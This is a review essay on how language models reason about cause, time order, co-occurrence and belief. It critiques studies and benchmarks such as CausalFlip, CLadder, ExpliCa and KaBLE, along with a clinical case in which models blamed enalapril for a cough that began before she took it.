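Joshi and colleagues first trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model on statements about the order of events. One copy was trained only on sentences that mention the earlier event first ("event10 preceded event12"), and the other only on sentences that mention the later event first ("event12 followed event10"). Both sets of sentences carry the same information. The table shows how often each copy chose the true causal statement.

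| Order of mention in training | Test statement mentions the cause first | Test statement mentions the effect first |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier event first | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Later event first | 0% | 100% |

After training on "X happens before Y", the model almost always chose "X is caused by Y". This gets the causal direction backwards but keeps the events in the order used in training. Versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters also followed the order of mention.

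Joshi and colleagues suspect the models learned this habit from ordinary text. They searched a public collection of training text for 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and lung cancer, and found that the cause came first in 60.77% of the places where the two terms appeared close together. That majority seems too small to explain such extreme results.

Another of their tests suggests a simpler explanation: the model had learned that "12" comes after "10", and it preferred any sentence with the numbers in that order. When they replaced the causal test statements with non-causal ones, such as "X is related to Y", the copy trained with the earlier event first scored 98.14% and 0.92%, so the word "cause" made hardly any difference.

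Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about family relations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small models from scratch on invented names and found that the models could learn how "father" and "son" relate, yet still failed when a question reversed the order of the names. Diffusion models, which do not write from left to right, did not fail in this way. The position shortcut therefore probably reflects the direction in which left-to-right models learn to predict words more than a rule that whatever comes first is the cause.

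Models' reliance on order of mention is also easy to reduce. Joshi and colleagues reversed the order in 10 to 20% of the training sentences, which was enough to narrow the gap. Zhu and colleagues found that training on both orders helps, too. But order cues can still mislead newer models on questions about time. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), when a list of events contradicted their order in time, Gemini got only 37.5% or 23.2% of before-and-after questions right, depending on how the passage narrated the events.

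### What remains when the order of mention is mixed

When the training text includes both orders, the model can no longer infer the answer from position. Joshi and colleagues then tested what the 7-billion-parameter model could deduce from each kind of statement.

| Training statements | Deduction tested | Accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y does not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
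| X and Y happened in different places | No causal relation | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X causes Y | 28.70% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X does not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The deduction from time is valid, since an effect cannot precede its cause. The deduction from place is more doubtful, because a dam that breaks in one valley can flood a town in another, and Joshi and colleagues allow for such indirect causes. They tested the deduction from place only on unrelated events, so a model that always answered "no causal relation" would have scored 100%.

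The last two rows concern counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. Neither result is clearly different from guessing. Larger models did better on negative counterfactuals but still failed on positive ones. Joshi and colleagues take this as a reason to question whether language models understand causality.

The format of the training text may be partly to blame. A typical item is a question about whether event12 would still have happened without event10, followed by "yes" or "no". Because the answer comes after both event numbers, a model that predicts each word from the words before it gets the same practice at predicting the numbers whichever answer follows, and the test scores only the numbers. Statements about time, by contrast, end in an event number, as the test statements do. Several items are also strangely worded, stipulating that event12 has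 "no other causes" and then stating that it would have happened without event10, which leaves it with no cause at all.

The models trained on statements about time committed the post hoc fallacy. Trained on "X happened before Y", they chose "X causes Y" more than a third of the time, and the rate rose as the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. When Joshi and colleagues offered only two options, "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", the smallest model chose "X causes Y" for 71.29% of pairs.

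One third is too low a baseline for the three-way test. Knowing that X came first rules out "Y causes X" but not the other two options, and there is no option for "the text does not say". A model that reasoned perfectly would have to guess between those two, so it would choose "X causes Y" half the time. The two-way result is better evidence, because 77 out of 108 is far more than random guessing would produce.

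### Time order or co-occurrence

Every pair in this test is causal in the hidden graph, so a model that says event10 causes event12 is correct. Joshi and colleagues still count this as an error because the order in time doesn't justify the claim. The rise in errors with model size could equally be described as larger models getting better at recovering the graph.

Showing that time order alone produces the answer would require testing pairs of events that are ordered in time but causally unrelated. The scenarios contain many such pairs, but the published results for the models trained on time order cover only causally related pairs.

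This matters because the training text also gives a clue through how often two events appear together. Suppose event10 is the only cause of event12. Every chain that reaches event12 must then pass through event10, so a scenario that uses event12's chain normally includes event10 too. An unrelated event, say event40, appears only if the program happens to pick its chain as well. If 100 scenarios include event12, event10 might be available in all of them and event40 in 30. The program picks the partner for each sentence at random from the events in the scenario, so event12 would share a sentence with event10 about three times as often as with event40.

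If event10 and event12 keep appearing together, always in the same order, a reader has better grounds for suspecting a cause than order alone provides. Models can extract this kind of information. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained tiny models on shuffled groups of three symbols, in which one symbol stood for a common cause of the other two. The models learned that once the cause is known, one effect gives no further information about the other. Time order could settle the direction of causation, which co-occurrence leaves open because a chain in which A causes B and B causes C produces the same pattern.

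Fine-tuned models also seem to draw new conclusions from co-occurrence alone when time plays no part. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five models on text about invented people. The text gave everyone's country and, for a fifth of them, a programming language that always matched the country. For the remaining people, Llama 3 8B ranked the matching language near the top of ten candidates, at an average of 0.77, where 0 is first place and guessing would give 4.5. Qwen 2 7B did worse, with an average of 3.63. Huang and colleagues call such conclusions hallucinations because country and programming language have no causal connection. That seems harsh, since the match held for everyone whose language the text gave.

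Still, co-occurrence alone cannot explain the post hoc result. All three competing statements contain the same two events, and half of the causal wordings mention the cause first while half mention the effect first. A model that had learned only which event numbers appear together would have no basis for favoring "event10 causes event12" over the reverse, so the models must have learned something about time.

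They need not have inferred a cause, though. Suppose a model merely treats "can cause" as if it meant "preceded", and has seen event10 equally often with four events, two earlier and two later. Event12 is one of the later ones. The model would then complete three sentences like this:

| Sentence to complete | Events that fit | Probability of event12 |
|---|---|---|
| event10 can cause event… | The two later ones | 1/2 |
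| event10 can be caused by event… | The two earlier ones | 0 |
| There is no causal relation between event10 and event… | All four | 1/4 |

The model chooses "event10 causes event12" without weighing any evidence for a cause. The same habit would make "event12 can cause event10" very unlikely, which would help the model pass the valid test from the previous table. So the 76.85% that Joshi and colleagues count as correct reasoning and the 71.29% that they count as a fallacy may have the same source. One could still call this habit a post hoc shortcut, since it leads from order to cause, but it is a confusion about words rather than a theory of what makes things happen.

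The probability a model gives to the last word of a statement is a poor guide to whether it accepts the statement. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. The models then gave the city's name about the same probability after "is not" as after "is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 100% of simple questions about such facts but only 38.8% of those that required combining two facts. Joshi and colleagues' models must have been more sensitive to negation than this, because otherwise they would have scored near 50% on the two-way test.

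Joshi and colleagues could have used a better measure by asking their models directly whether one event caused another. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*. They invented 100 causal relations between made-up words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", stated them outright up to 1,000 times in the training text, and then asked the model whether one caused the other. The model answered more accurately when the text had stated a relation more often, and it said "yes" less often when the text also contained reversed or negated versions.

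The most useful experiment would use pairs of unrelated events that always occur in the same order, mentioning some pairs often and others rarely. If only temporal order matters, a model should call frequent and rare pairs causal equally often. If co-occurrence also matters, it should call the rare pairs causal less often. Studies still omit this comparison. For example, *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production* (November 2026) includes no texts whose events follow a temporal order without a causal relation.

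### Repair by explicit statements

Joshi and colleagues also tried to remove the fallacy through training. For some causal pairs, they added sentences such as "event10 can cause event12" to the scenarios. For unrelated pairs, they added denials such as "event6 does not cause event8", sometimes in a scenario that also put event6 before event8. They then tested the model on causal pairs whose relation had never been stated explicitly. The model chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y", and they conclude that it had learned not to infer causes from order.

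But "no causal relation" is false for these pairs, and the text supports it no better than it supports "X causes Y". A model that had become more likely to deny causation for any pair would give the same answers. To rule this out, one would need to check whether the model denied causation more often for unrelated pairs than for causal ones.

Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, report accuracy on both causal and non-causal pairs of real events from news stories. Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B called almost every pair causal. Judging by their published averages, fine-tuning on written reasoning raised its accuracy on non-causal pairs from 11% to 63% but lowered its accuracy on causal pairs from 95% to 69%. This is a real improvement, but some of it comes from the model answering "no" more often for both kinds of pair.

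### CausalFlip

Another way to control for co-occurrence is to ask two questions about the same events that have opposite answers. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, published in February 2026, do this with everyday events. One pair concerns umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No)
- Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes)

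The benchmark has three parts. In the confounder part, one event causes the other two, as in this example. In the chain part, the first event causes the second, which causes the third. In the collider part, two events separately cause the third. Half of the pairs in each part have a different causal structure that reverses both answers, so a model cannot rely on the form of the question. The benchmark also uses two styles of wording.

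Wang and colleagues put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the training question most similar to each test question has the opposite answer. A model that copied the answer from the most similar example would get nearly every test question wrong.

The experiment compared four versions of Llama 3.2 3B: one without further training, one trained on answers only, one trained on written reasoning followed by the answer, and one trained on reasoning that was gradually removed from the training objective. Each part has 1,000 test questions, and guessing would score 50%.

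| Part | No further training | Answers only | Written reasoning | Gradually removed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Chain | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| Collider | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% | 84.9% |

The simplest interpretation of the low scores for answer-only training is that it taught the model very little. Accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, and it rose in two of the three parts. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to reliance on similar wording, but the scores don't support this, because copying from the most similar question would have pushed accuracy towards zero. A second model, IBM's PowerMoE-3B, stayed between 50.0% and 53.2% with and without this training, as we'd expect from a model that is mostly guessing.

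Training on reasoning clearly helped, but the train-test split makes it hard to say why. The training reasoning for the umbrella question states that umbrella sales do not lead to traffic jams, and that adjusting for the monsoon season removes the link between them. The test question asks about the same three events, whose causal structure this reasoning already describes. The model may have learned to reason about causes, or it may have memorized that structure and used it to answer the test question. Testing it on events that appear nowhere in the training set would help to distinguish these explanations.

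Wang and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences before the reasoning in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 points with written reasoning and by 9.2 points when the reasoning was gradually removed. They interpret the smaller drop as less dependence on surface meaning, but it shows only that this method is less affected by one particular distraction.

CausalFlip cannot be used to determine whether models commit the post hoc fallacy, because its questions do not give the order of events. But unlike Joshi and colleagues' test, it includes questions about events that go together without one causing the other, such as umbrella sales and traffic jams. The published scores combine these questions with the rest, so we cannot tell how often a model mistook the association for a cause.

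## Causal judgements on altered texts

Fine-tuning on invented events shows what a model can learn from new text. To test which cues a trained model already relies on, researchers can keep the causal facts in a text fixed, change one cue, and see whether the model's answer changes. The cue might be the order in which the text mentions events, a word such as "then" or "so", or how familiar the events are.

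Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, give a small example. They simulated data on a drink and its effect on health. The drink was good for people in one version of the data and bad for them in the other. Three models saw each version under two brand names, HealthPlus and UltraSugar, and reached these conclusions:

| Brand name | True effect in the data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
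|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

Each model got two of the four cases right, so accuracy does not distinguish them. But GPT-4o and Gemini changed their answer whenever the name changed and never when the data changed. Claude's answer did not change with the name, but apparently it did not change with the data either. This is only one scenario, and a model that can't work out an effect from a table of numbers has little except the name to base its answer on.

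### Stories told backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, published in October 2024, used the method on about 2,500 short stories. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

1. A model lists some events, and the researchers link a few of them into a causal chain, such as art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser.
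2. The model writes one sentence for each link. A forward story follows the chain and mentions each cause before its effect. A reverse story starts from the last link and mentions each effect before its cause.
3. The researchers pick ten pairs of events from the chain and ask whether one event caused the other, directly or indirectly.

The reverse story about the exhibition first states that the wine tasting made the fundraiser possible, and then that the exhibition led to the wine tasting. Both links are explicit, so a reader needs no background knowledge. When team members read 100 stories without seeing the chains, they recovered the correct order for 98%.

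GPT-4o did very well on forward stories, but its accuracy was lower on reverse stories and fell further as the chains got longer. Asking for a chain of thought or adding worked examples made little difference. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models rely on stories mentioning causes before effects. This is the position shortcut, which Joshi and colleagues had produced by fine-tuning models on sentences with a fixed order. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already described a related "narrative bias", the tendency to assume that events happened in the order in which a text mentions them.

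Reversing a story changes the position of the causes, but it also makes the causal chain harder to follow. To work out whether the exhibition led to the fundraiser, a reader of the reverse story has to start with the second sentence and then go back to the first. This is extra work even for a reader with no expectations about order, and it grows with the length of the chain. Questions about neighbouring events would avoid this problem, because a single sentence contains the answer. If models still made more errors on reverse stories, the position of the causes would be the likely reason.

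The best evidence for the position shortcut comes from another part of the study. Yamin and colleagues asked the model to extract the whole causal chain from the story, then read the answers off that chain themselves. Accuracy on reverse stories rose to the level of forward ones, so the model could recover the order from the text. But the improvement disappeared when they gave the model both the story and its extracted chain, explained that each event in the chain causes all the later ones, and asked the question again. The story still misled the model, even though the answer was in the prompt and the model no longer had to combine any sentences.

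### Stories that contradict stored knowledge

The same study varied how well the stories fit what the model learned in training. In one story, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which causes happiness, which improves cognitive function. GPT-4o did poorly when asked about such unusual links, even though the story states them in forward order.

A second experiment used CauseNet, a database of causal claims from the web. To find links that conflict with the model's stored knowledge, Yamin and colleagues asked the model whether one event typically affects the other and whether such an effect would be unusual. About 5% of the links conflicted, including one from streambank erosion to higher prices. The researchers then compared 100 stories that contained a conflicting link with 100 that did not, all in forward order.

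| Text | Conflict with stored knowledge? | Plain question | Chain of thought | Extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences written by a model | No | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Sentences written by a model | Yes | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web | No | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web | Yes | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Accuracy on the model-written stories drops by about 33 points when the link is unusual, even though the causal wording is equally explicit. This is good evidence that familiarity affects the answer.

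Judging by the published prompt, the correct answer for these pairs was always "yes", so the model erred by denying causes stated in the story. This is the opposite of the post hoc fallacy, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, September 2026), a survey, distinguishes "causal hallucination", in which a model sees causes that aren't there, from "causal neglect", in which it wrongly says the text contains too little information. The survey reports causal neglect in Alibaba's Qwen models. A test on which the correct answer is always the same can detect only one of these two faults.

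The stories made from web sentences also have a problem with the answer key. CauseNet contains the chain bankruptcy → bad credit → rejection → anger. In the story for this chain, one sentence describes a bully whose anger comes from rejection, and another says that lenders reject people with bad credit. These are different kinds of rejection, so a careful reader would deny that bankruptcy leads to anger in this text and would be marked wrong. Joining unrelated sentences also easily produces odd links, so the conflicting stories probably contain disproportionately many of them, which may partly explain why accuracy is lowest in the bottom row.

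The improvement from extracting a chain is less impressive than it looks because the prompt tells the model to arrange all the events in a single chain, which rules out the answer that two events are causally unrelated. A model can put streambank erosion before higher prices without inferring that erosion raises prices. Even a random arrangement would get half of the pairs right. For a fair comparison, the plain question would also have to say that all the events form one chain. In stories with branching causes, extracting a graph did not clearly improve accuracy, as we'd expect if much of the benefit came from the single-chain instruction.

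### Time words and causal words

A text can also suggest a cause through its connectives. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) used 600 pairs of sentences, each pair describing two events. It joined each pair with two causal connectives ("so" and "because") and two temporal ones ("then" and "after"), in both orders, which gave 4,800 items. Fifteen native English speakers rated how acceptable each item was on a scale from 1 to 10, and the connective with the highest average rating became the correct answer. Pairs for which every connective got low ratings counted as unrelated.

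They tested seven models in three formats: rating each sentence as the human participants had done, filling in a missing connective, and choosing a connective from four lettered options. GPT-4o was the best of the seven overall. Its accuracy without examples was:

| Correct connective | Order of mention | Rating | Fill in the blank | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | Cause first | 78% | 16% | 42% |
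| because | Effect first | 72% | 83% | 72% |
| then | Earlier event first | 72% | 49% | 62% |
| after | Later event first | 52% | 76% | 36% |

GPT-4o did slightly better with "so" than with "because" when it rated sentences, but far worse in the other two formats. If it simply expected causes to come first, it should have done better with "so" in all three. The wording of the prompt may explain the 16% in the fill-in format, because the published version lists "thus" among the options instead of "so". "Jude walked under the rain for an hour, thus Jude got sick" is stilted enough that a model might prefer "then".

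Miliani and colleagues conclude that models tend to mistake temporal relations for causal ones. Their error analysis supports this for the GPT models, but not for all seven models tested. When rating sentences, Google's Gemma tended to make the opposite mistake, and Falcon, a small open model, favoured "after" for nearly every item. Falcon scored 88% on the "after" items and at most 5% on each of the other types.

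They also measured which connective made each sentence most probable for the five open models. By this measure, the models averaged 89% on "so" items and 19% on "after" items. These scores could reflect a bias towards causal readings, or the models could assign "so" a higher probability than "after" in almost any sentence.

The answer key adds some uncertainty because it counts the top-rated connective as correct however small its lead. One example in the prompts joins "The girl put her books in the backpack" to "The girl finished her homework" with "after". "Because" would also be natural, since finishing her homework is a plausible reason for putting the books away, but a model that chose it would appear to have mistaken a time relation for a causal one. Comparing the full ratings avoids this problem. When software restricted GPT-4o's output to valid ratings, the rank correlation between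 its ratings and people's was 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings.

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) uses invented events, so none are familiar to the models. In a typical item, the model reads that Daxday happened once Wugfest took place, and must answer which event started first. Moving "Once Wugfest took place" to the front reverses the order of mention but not the order in time. The 17 open models generally scored above chance on these items, and models trained in step-by-step reasoning did best. So models can, at least sometimes, get time order from the words alone. But these items do not require models to judge whether the first event caused the second.

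### A cough that began before the medicine

In September 2025, the physician Peter Farag gave eight models a short case. A woman with asthma and recent weight gain starts coughing. She then visits her doctor for a regular check-up and forgets to mention the cough. The doctor happens to find high blood pressure and prescribes enalapril. The model has to determine what triggered the cough and should ask for clarification until it is confident.

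Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs well known for causing a dry cough. But this woman had forgotten to mention her cough, so she must already have had it, and the drug did not trigger it. Polevikov (2026) reports in *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* that all eight models still attributed the cough to the drug, and none asked a question first. Some advised stopping the drug, which would have left her high blood pressure untreated.

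Farag repeated the test on 13 models in March 2026. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time. xAI's Grok 4.20 was sometimes right. The other eleven, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed every time, and most still gave enalapril as the cause.

This case separates two shortcuts that usually lead to the same answer. One is the post hoc fallacy, which treats an event as the cause of another because it came earlier. The other treats one thing as the cause of another because the two usually go together. The post hoc fallacy might lead a model to name the woman's asthma or weight gain as the cause of her cough, but not a drug she had yet to take. The position shortcut would not lead it to the drug either, since the text mentions the cough first. The familiar association between ACE inhibitors and coughs explains the error much better.

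A model could make this mistake by misreading the timeline because it expects the drug to come first, or by reading the timeline correctly and disregarding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the first round, apparently did the latter. It wrote that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose" and still attributed the cough to the drug.

The test is informal and uses a single case that reads like an exam question. In exam questions, the mention of a drug is usually a clue, and enalapril is also the last thing the case mentions. Changing the drug and its timing would show how much each matters. The table gives the predictions for four versions of the case, two of which use a drug with an invented name.

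| Drug | When she started taking it | "It came earlier" | "They usually go together" | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enalapril | Before the cough | Blames the drug | Blames the drug | The drug is a strong suspect |
| Enalapril | After the cough began | Does not | Blames the drug | The drug is not the trigger |
| Invented drug | Before the cough | Blames the drug | Does not | The text leaves it open |
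| Invented drug | After the cough began | Does not | Does not | The drug is not the trigger |

Farag's case is the version in which the woman's cough begins before she takes enalapril. If models also named an invented drug as the cause when she took it only after the cough began, neither shortcut would explain the error, and the exam-like format would become the most likely explanation.

Farag's official diagnosis of silent reflux, in which stomach contents irritate the throat without causing heartburn, is also debatable. The weight gain fits reflux, but asthma causes coughs too, and the text doesn't include enough detail to tell which is responsible. Only enalapril can be ruled out with certainty, so the number of models that attributed the cough to the drug is more informative than the number that failed to diagnose reflux.

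Farag ran the case 40 times on Grok, which answers after a debate among several copies of itself. Polevikov gives success rates of 0% for debates under 25 seconds, 2.5% for those under 33 seconds and 97.5% for longer ones. These figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of a single total rather than success rates, and we can't tell how often Grok was right. More helpfully, Farag observed that Grok succeeded when one of the copies checked the timeline, which points to the missing step.

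A larger test, *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026), also suggests that models confuse association with cause. Each question presents two statements and asks whether the second explains the first. The best models level off at 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Models generally reject the explanation when either statement is false. They have much more trouble when both statements are true and concern the same subject, but neither explains the other.

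### Newer models

The drink example comes from the CausalPitfalls benchmark, which covers 15 well-known statistical traps. One is Simpson's paradox, in which a drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. This can happen if younger patients, who recover more often anyway, are more likely to take the drug. For each trap, Du and colleagues wrote five versions of the question. The easiest names the confounder (here age) and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest gives no hints. Models answered either directly from the data or after writing code to analyse it.

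| Model | Direct, most hints | Direct, no hints | With code, most hints | With code, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61% | 18% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 8% | 58% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 8% | 40% | 18% |

This comes close to the comparison missing from the clinical probes in Jullien and colleagues' study, because it varies how much the models are told about the flaw. The models did much worse when they had to notice the problem themselves. But the percentages are shares of points on a marking scheme, not of correct conclusions. The easiest question on Simpson's paradox asks for adjusted rates with confidence intervals and a recommendation, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. A brief, correct answer to the hardest question could lose points for leaving out an explanation that the question didn't ask for.

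These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested several of the newer models on a harder task. Its main test describes a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, with about 25 controls that the model can adjust. The model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The names are realistic, but the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so a model that relies on familiar associations will often go wrong.

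GPT-6 Astra found an acceptable repair and explained the cause adequately in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. The table shows how often the repair alone worked for four of the nine problem types.

| Type of problem | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| A control improves the reported result but not the real one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
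| Two independent causes | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The models often overcame a misleading correlation when they could run experiments. They nearly always failed when the system had two independent causes, or when a treatment helped one group and harmed another. Some models could often combine controls. GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of the systems in which two controls act mainly together and GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 50%, but Claude Opus 5.5 repaired only 3%. So a low overall score does not mainly reflect confusion between correlation and cause. The benchmark also does not measure how much familiarity influences the models, because it has no matching set of cases in which the names fit the causal roles.

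On a separate set of yes/no questions that specify which effect to investigate, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 100% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, but GPT-6 Astra scored only 62%. GPT-6 Astra's low score is more likely due to the software that ran the test than to an inability to answer simple causal questions, since the model did best at repairs. The software split the work into separate stages for planning, analysis and interpretation. On the harder questions in the same part of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with this software and 77% with a simpler setup.

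### Cues in generated benchmarks

Programs generate many causal tests by filling in templates, so researchers can control the causal facts and produce a virtually unlimited number of new questions. Two well-known examples date from 2023. Corr2Cause tests whether models can infer causation from statements about correlation alone. CLadder describes a causal structure, usually adds some probabilities, and asks a yes/no question, such as whether a treatment would make an outcome more likely.

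Clarke, Karn and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that many of CLadder's questions can be answered without causal reasoning. For questions about the effect of a treatment, comparing the first two probabilities, which are the rates of the outcome with and without the treatment, almost always gives the correct answer. In other data, the same comparison can make a useless cold remedy look effective if people with mild colds are more likely to take it. A model that confuses association with causation therefore scores almost as well on these CLadder questions as one that reasons correctly.

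To measure how well such cues predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions. It scored 87%, roughly as well as current language models. They also fine-tuned four open models that had scored between 52% and 64% on the benchmark. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

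Removing the causal structure and the background conditions from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. Without probabilities needed for the calculation, models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. But deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about 0%.

These results show that a high score on CLadder is weak evidence of causal reasoning, but they don't establish how the models get their answers. A model that isn't given the causal structure may guess it correctly from the names of the variables. Models may also get some questions right legitimately without the probabilities, because whether to adjust for a third factor depends on the causal structure, not the numbers. Clarke and colleagues think models probably learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. That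 would explain why scores have risen steadily since its release, but so would better reasoning. The developers have not published the training data, which could show which explanation is right.

Clarke and colleagues also tested models on CounterBench, a newer benchmark of similar counterfactual questions. Leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%, which the researchers take as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't carry over. Yet the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench must contain surface cues as well. Very different models all scored close to 50%, which is also a reason to check whether they interpret the questions differently from the answer key.

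The simplest safeguard that Clarke and colleagues propose is to train a basic classifier on the same benchmark and report its score next to the language models'. Researchers can also look for cues before running any model. Miliani and colleagues did this for ExpliCa by checking that the words in causal pairs were no more strongly associated with each other than those in temporal or unrelated pairs, so a model could not have told the three groups apart by word association alone.

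## Judgements about belief, knowledge and assertion

When a text reports what somebody believes or claims, language models sometimes disregard the report and answer from what they learned in training, and sometimes accept the belief or claim as true when they shouldn't.

### Confirming a stated belief

KaBLE, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation, tests whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford released it in October 2024 and published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that the researchers began with 1,000 sentences from ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half are true, and half are altered versions that are false. The researchers used each sentence in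 13 tasks, which gave 13,000 questions.

The best-known task uses the prompt "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is one of the 1,000 sentences. The correct answer is always "yes", because the question is about the speaker's belief, not whether p is true. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when p was true and 64.4% when p was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%, well below the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three options ("yes", "no" and "undeterminable").

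Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives separate averages for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and for GPT-4o and its successors.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when "I believe that p" is about a false p | 38.6% | 34.3% |
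| Drop when "Mary believes that p" is about a false p | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at spotting falsehoods, and they almost never made this error about third parties. But they were hardly any better at acknowledging a user's false belief.

The models corrected the user's false belief when the question was only whether the user held it. Some coverage reported the opposite, including Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, which states that the models "failed to correct the false belief".

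The lexical overlap shortcut cannot explain the error. The question repeats the statement almost exactly, so a model using this shortcut would have scored 100%.

### Fact-checking the user

People seldom ask others "Do I believe that?", so someone who asks it after saying "I believe that we use only 10% of our brains" probably doesn't want to be told what they believe. A listener could reasonably guess that they want the claim checked. A model that interprets the question this way has misunderstood the task, but it may still understand belief.

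The third-person results support this objection. "Does Mary believe that p?" requires the same inference but sounds like an ordinary comprehension question. Dolan reports that newer models were right about 95% of third-person false beliefs and 62.6% of first-person ones. Models that could not separate belief from truth at all would have failed at both. Small changes in wording also mattered. When the question became "Do I really believe that p?", which invites doubt about either the claim or the speaker's sincerity, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%.

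The two versions also differ in sincerity. In "Mary believes that p", a narrator vouches for Mary's belief, but a user who says "I believe that p" might be joking, especially if p is absurd. Zou describes models replying along the lines of "you don't really believe" it, which could come from this doubt. So the third-person results rule out a general inability to attribute false beliefs, but they don't establish that fact-checking is the cause.

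One of Zou's examples, though only an anecdote, is harder to attribute to an odd question. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou describes telling ChatGPT that the user believes humans use 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction the user believes they use. The obvious answer is 10%, but ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth.

In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim tested the objection directly in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*. They gave ten open models, the newest from the Qwen 3.5 family, KaBLE's first-person task with 18 ways of expressing a belief. They also added instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows accuracy when p was false.

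| Statement | No added instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe" and three similar phrases | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Forbidding fact-checking helped in every row. The models' written reasoning fits this result. In a sample, 42.9% of the chains of thought mainly checked the claim. When the claim was false, these chains led to the correct answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim call the problem "task confusion", meaning that the model answers whether the claim is true.

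The results for "I seriously doubt" suggest that the model might instead be answering whether the speaker is right. This slightly different confusion leads to different predictions when the speaker expresses doubt.

| Statement | p | "Is p true?" | "Is the speaker right?" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I believe that p | True | Yes | Yes | Yes |
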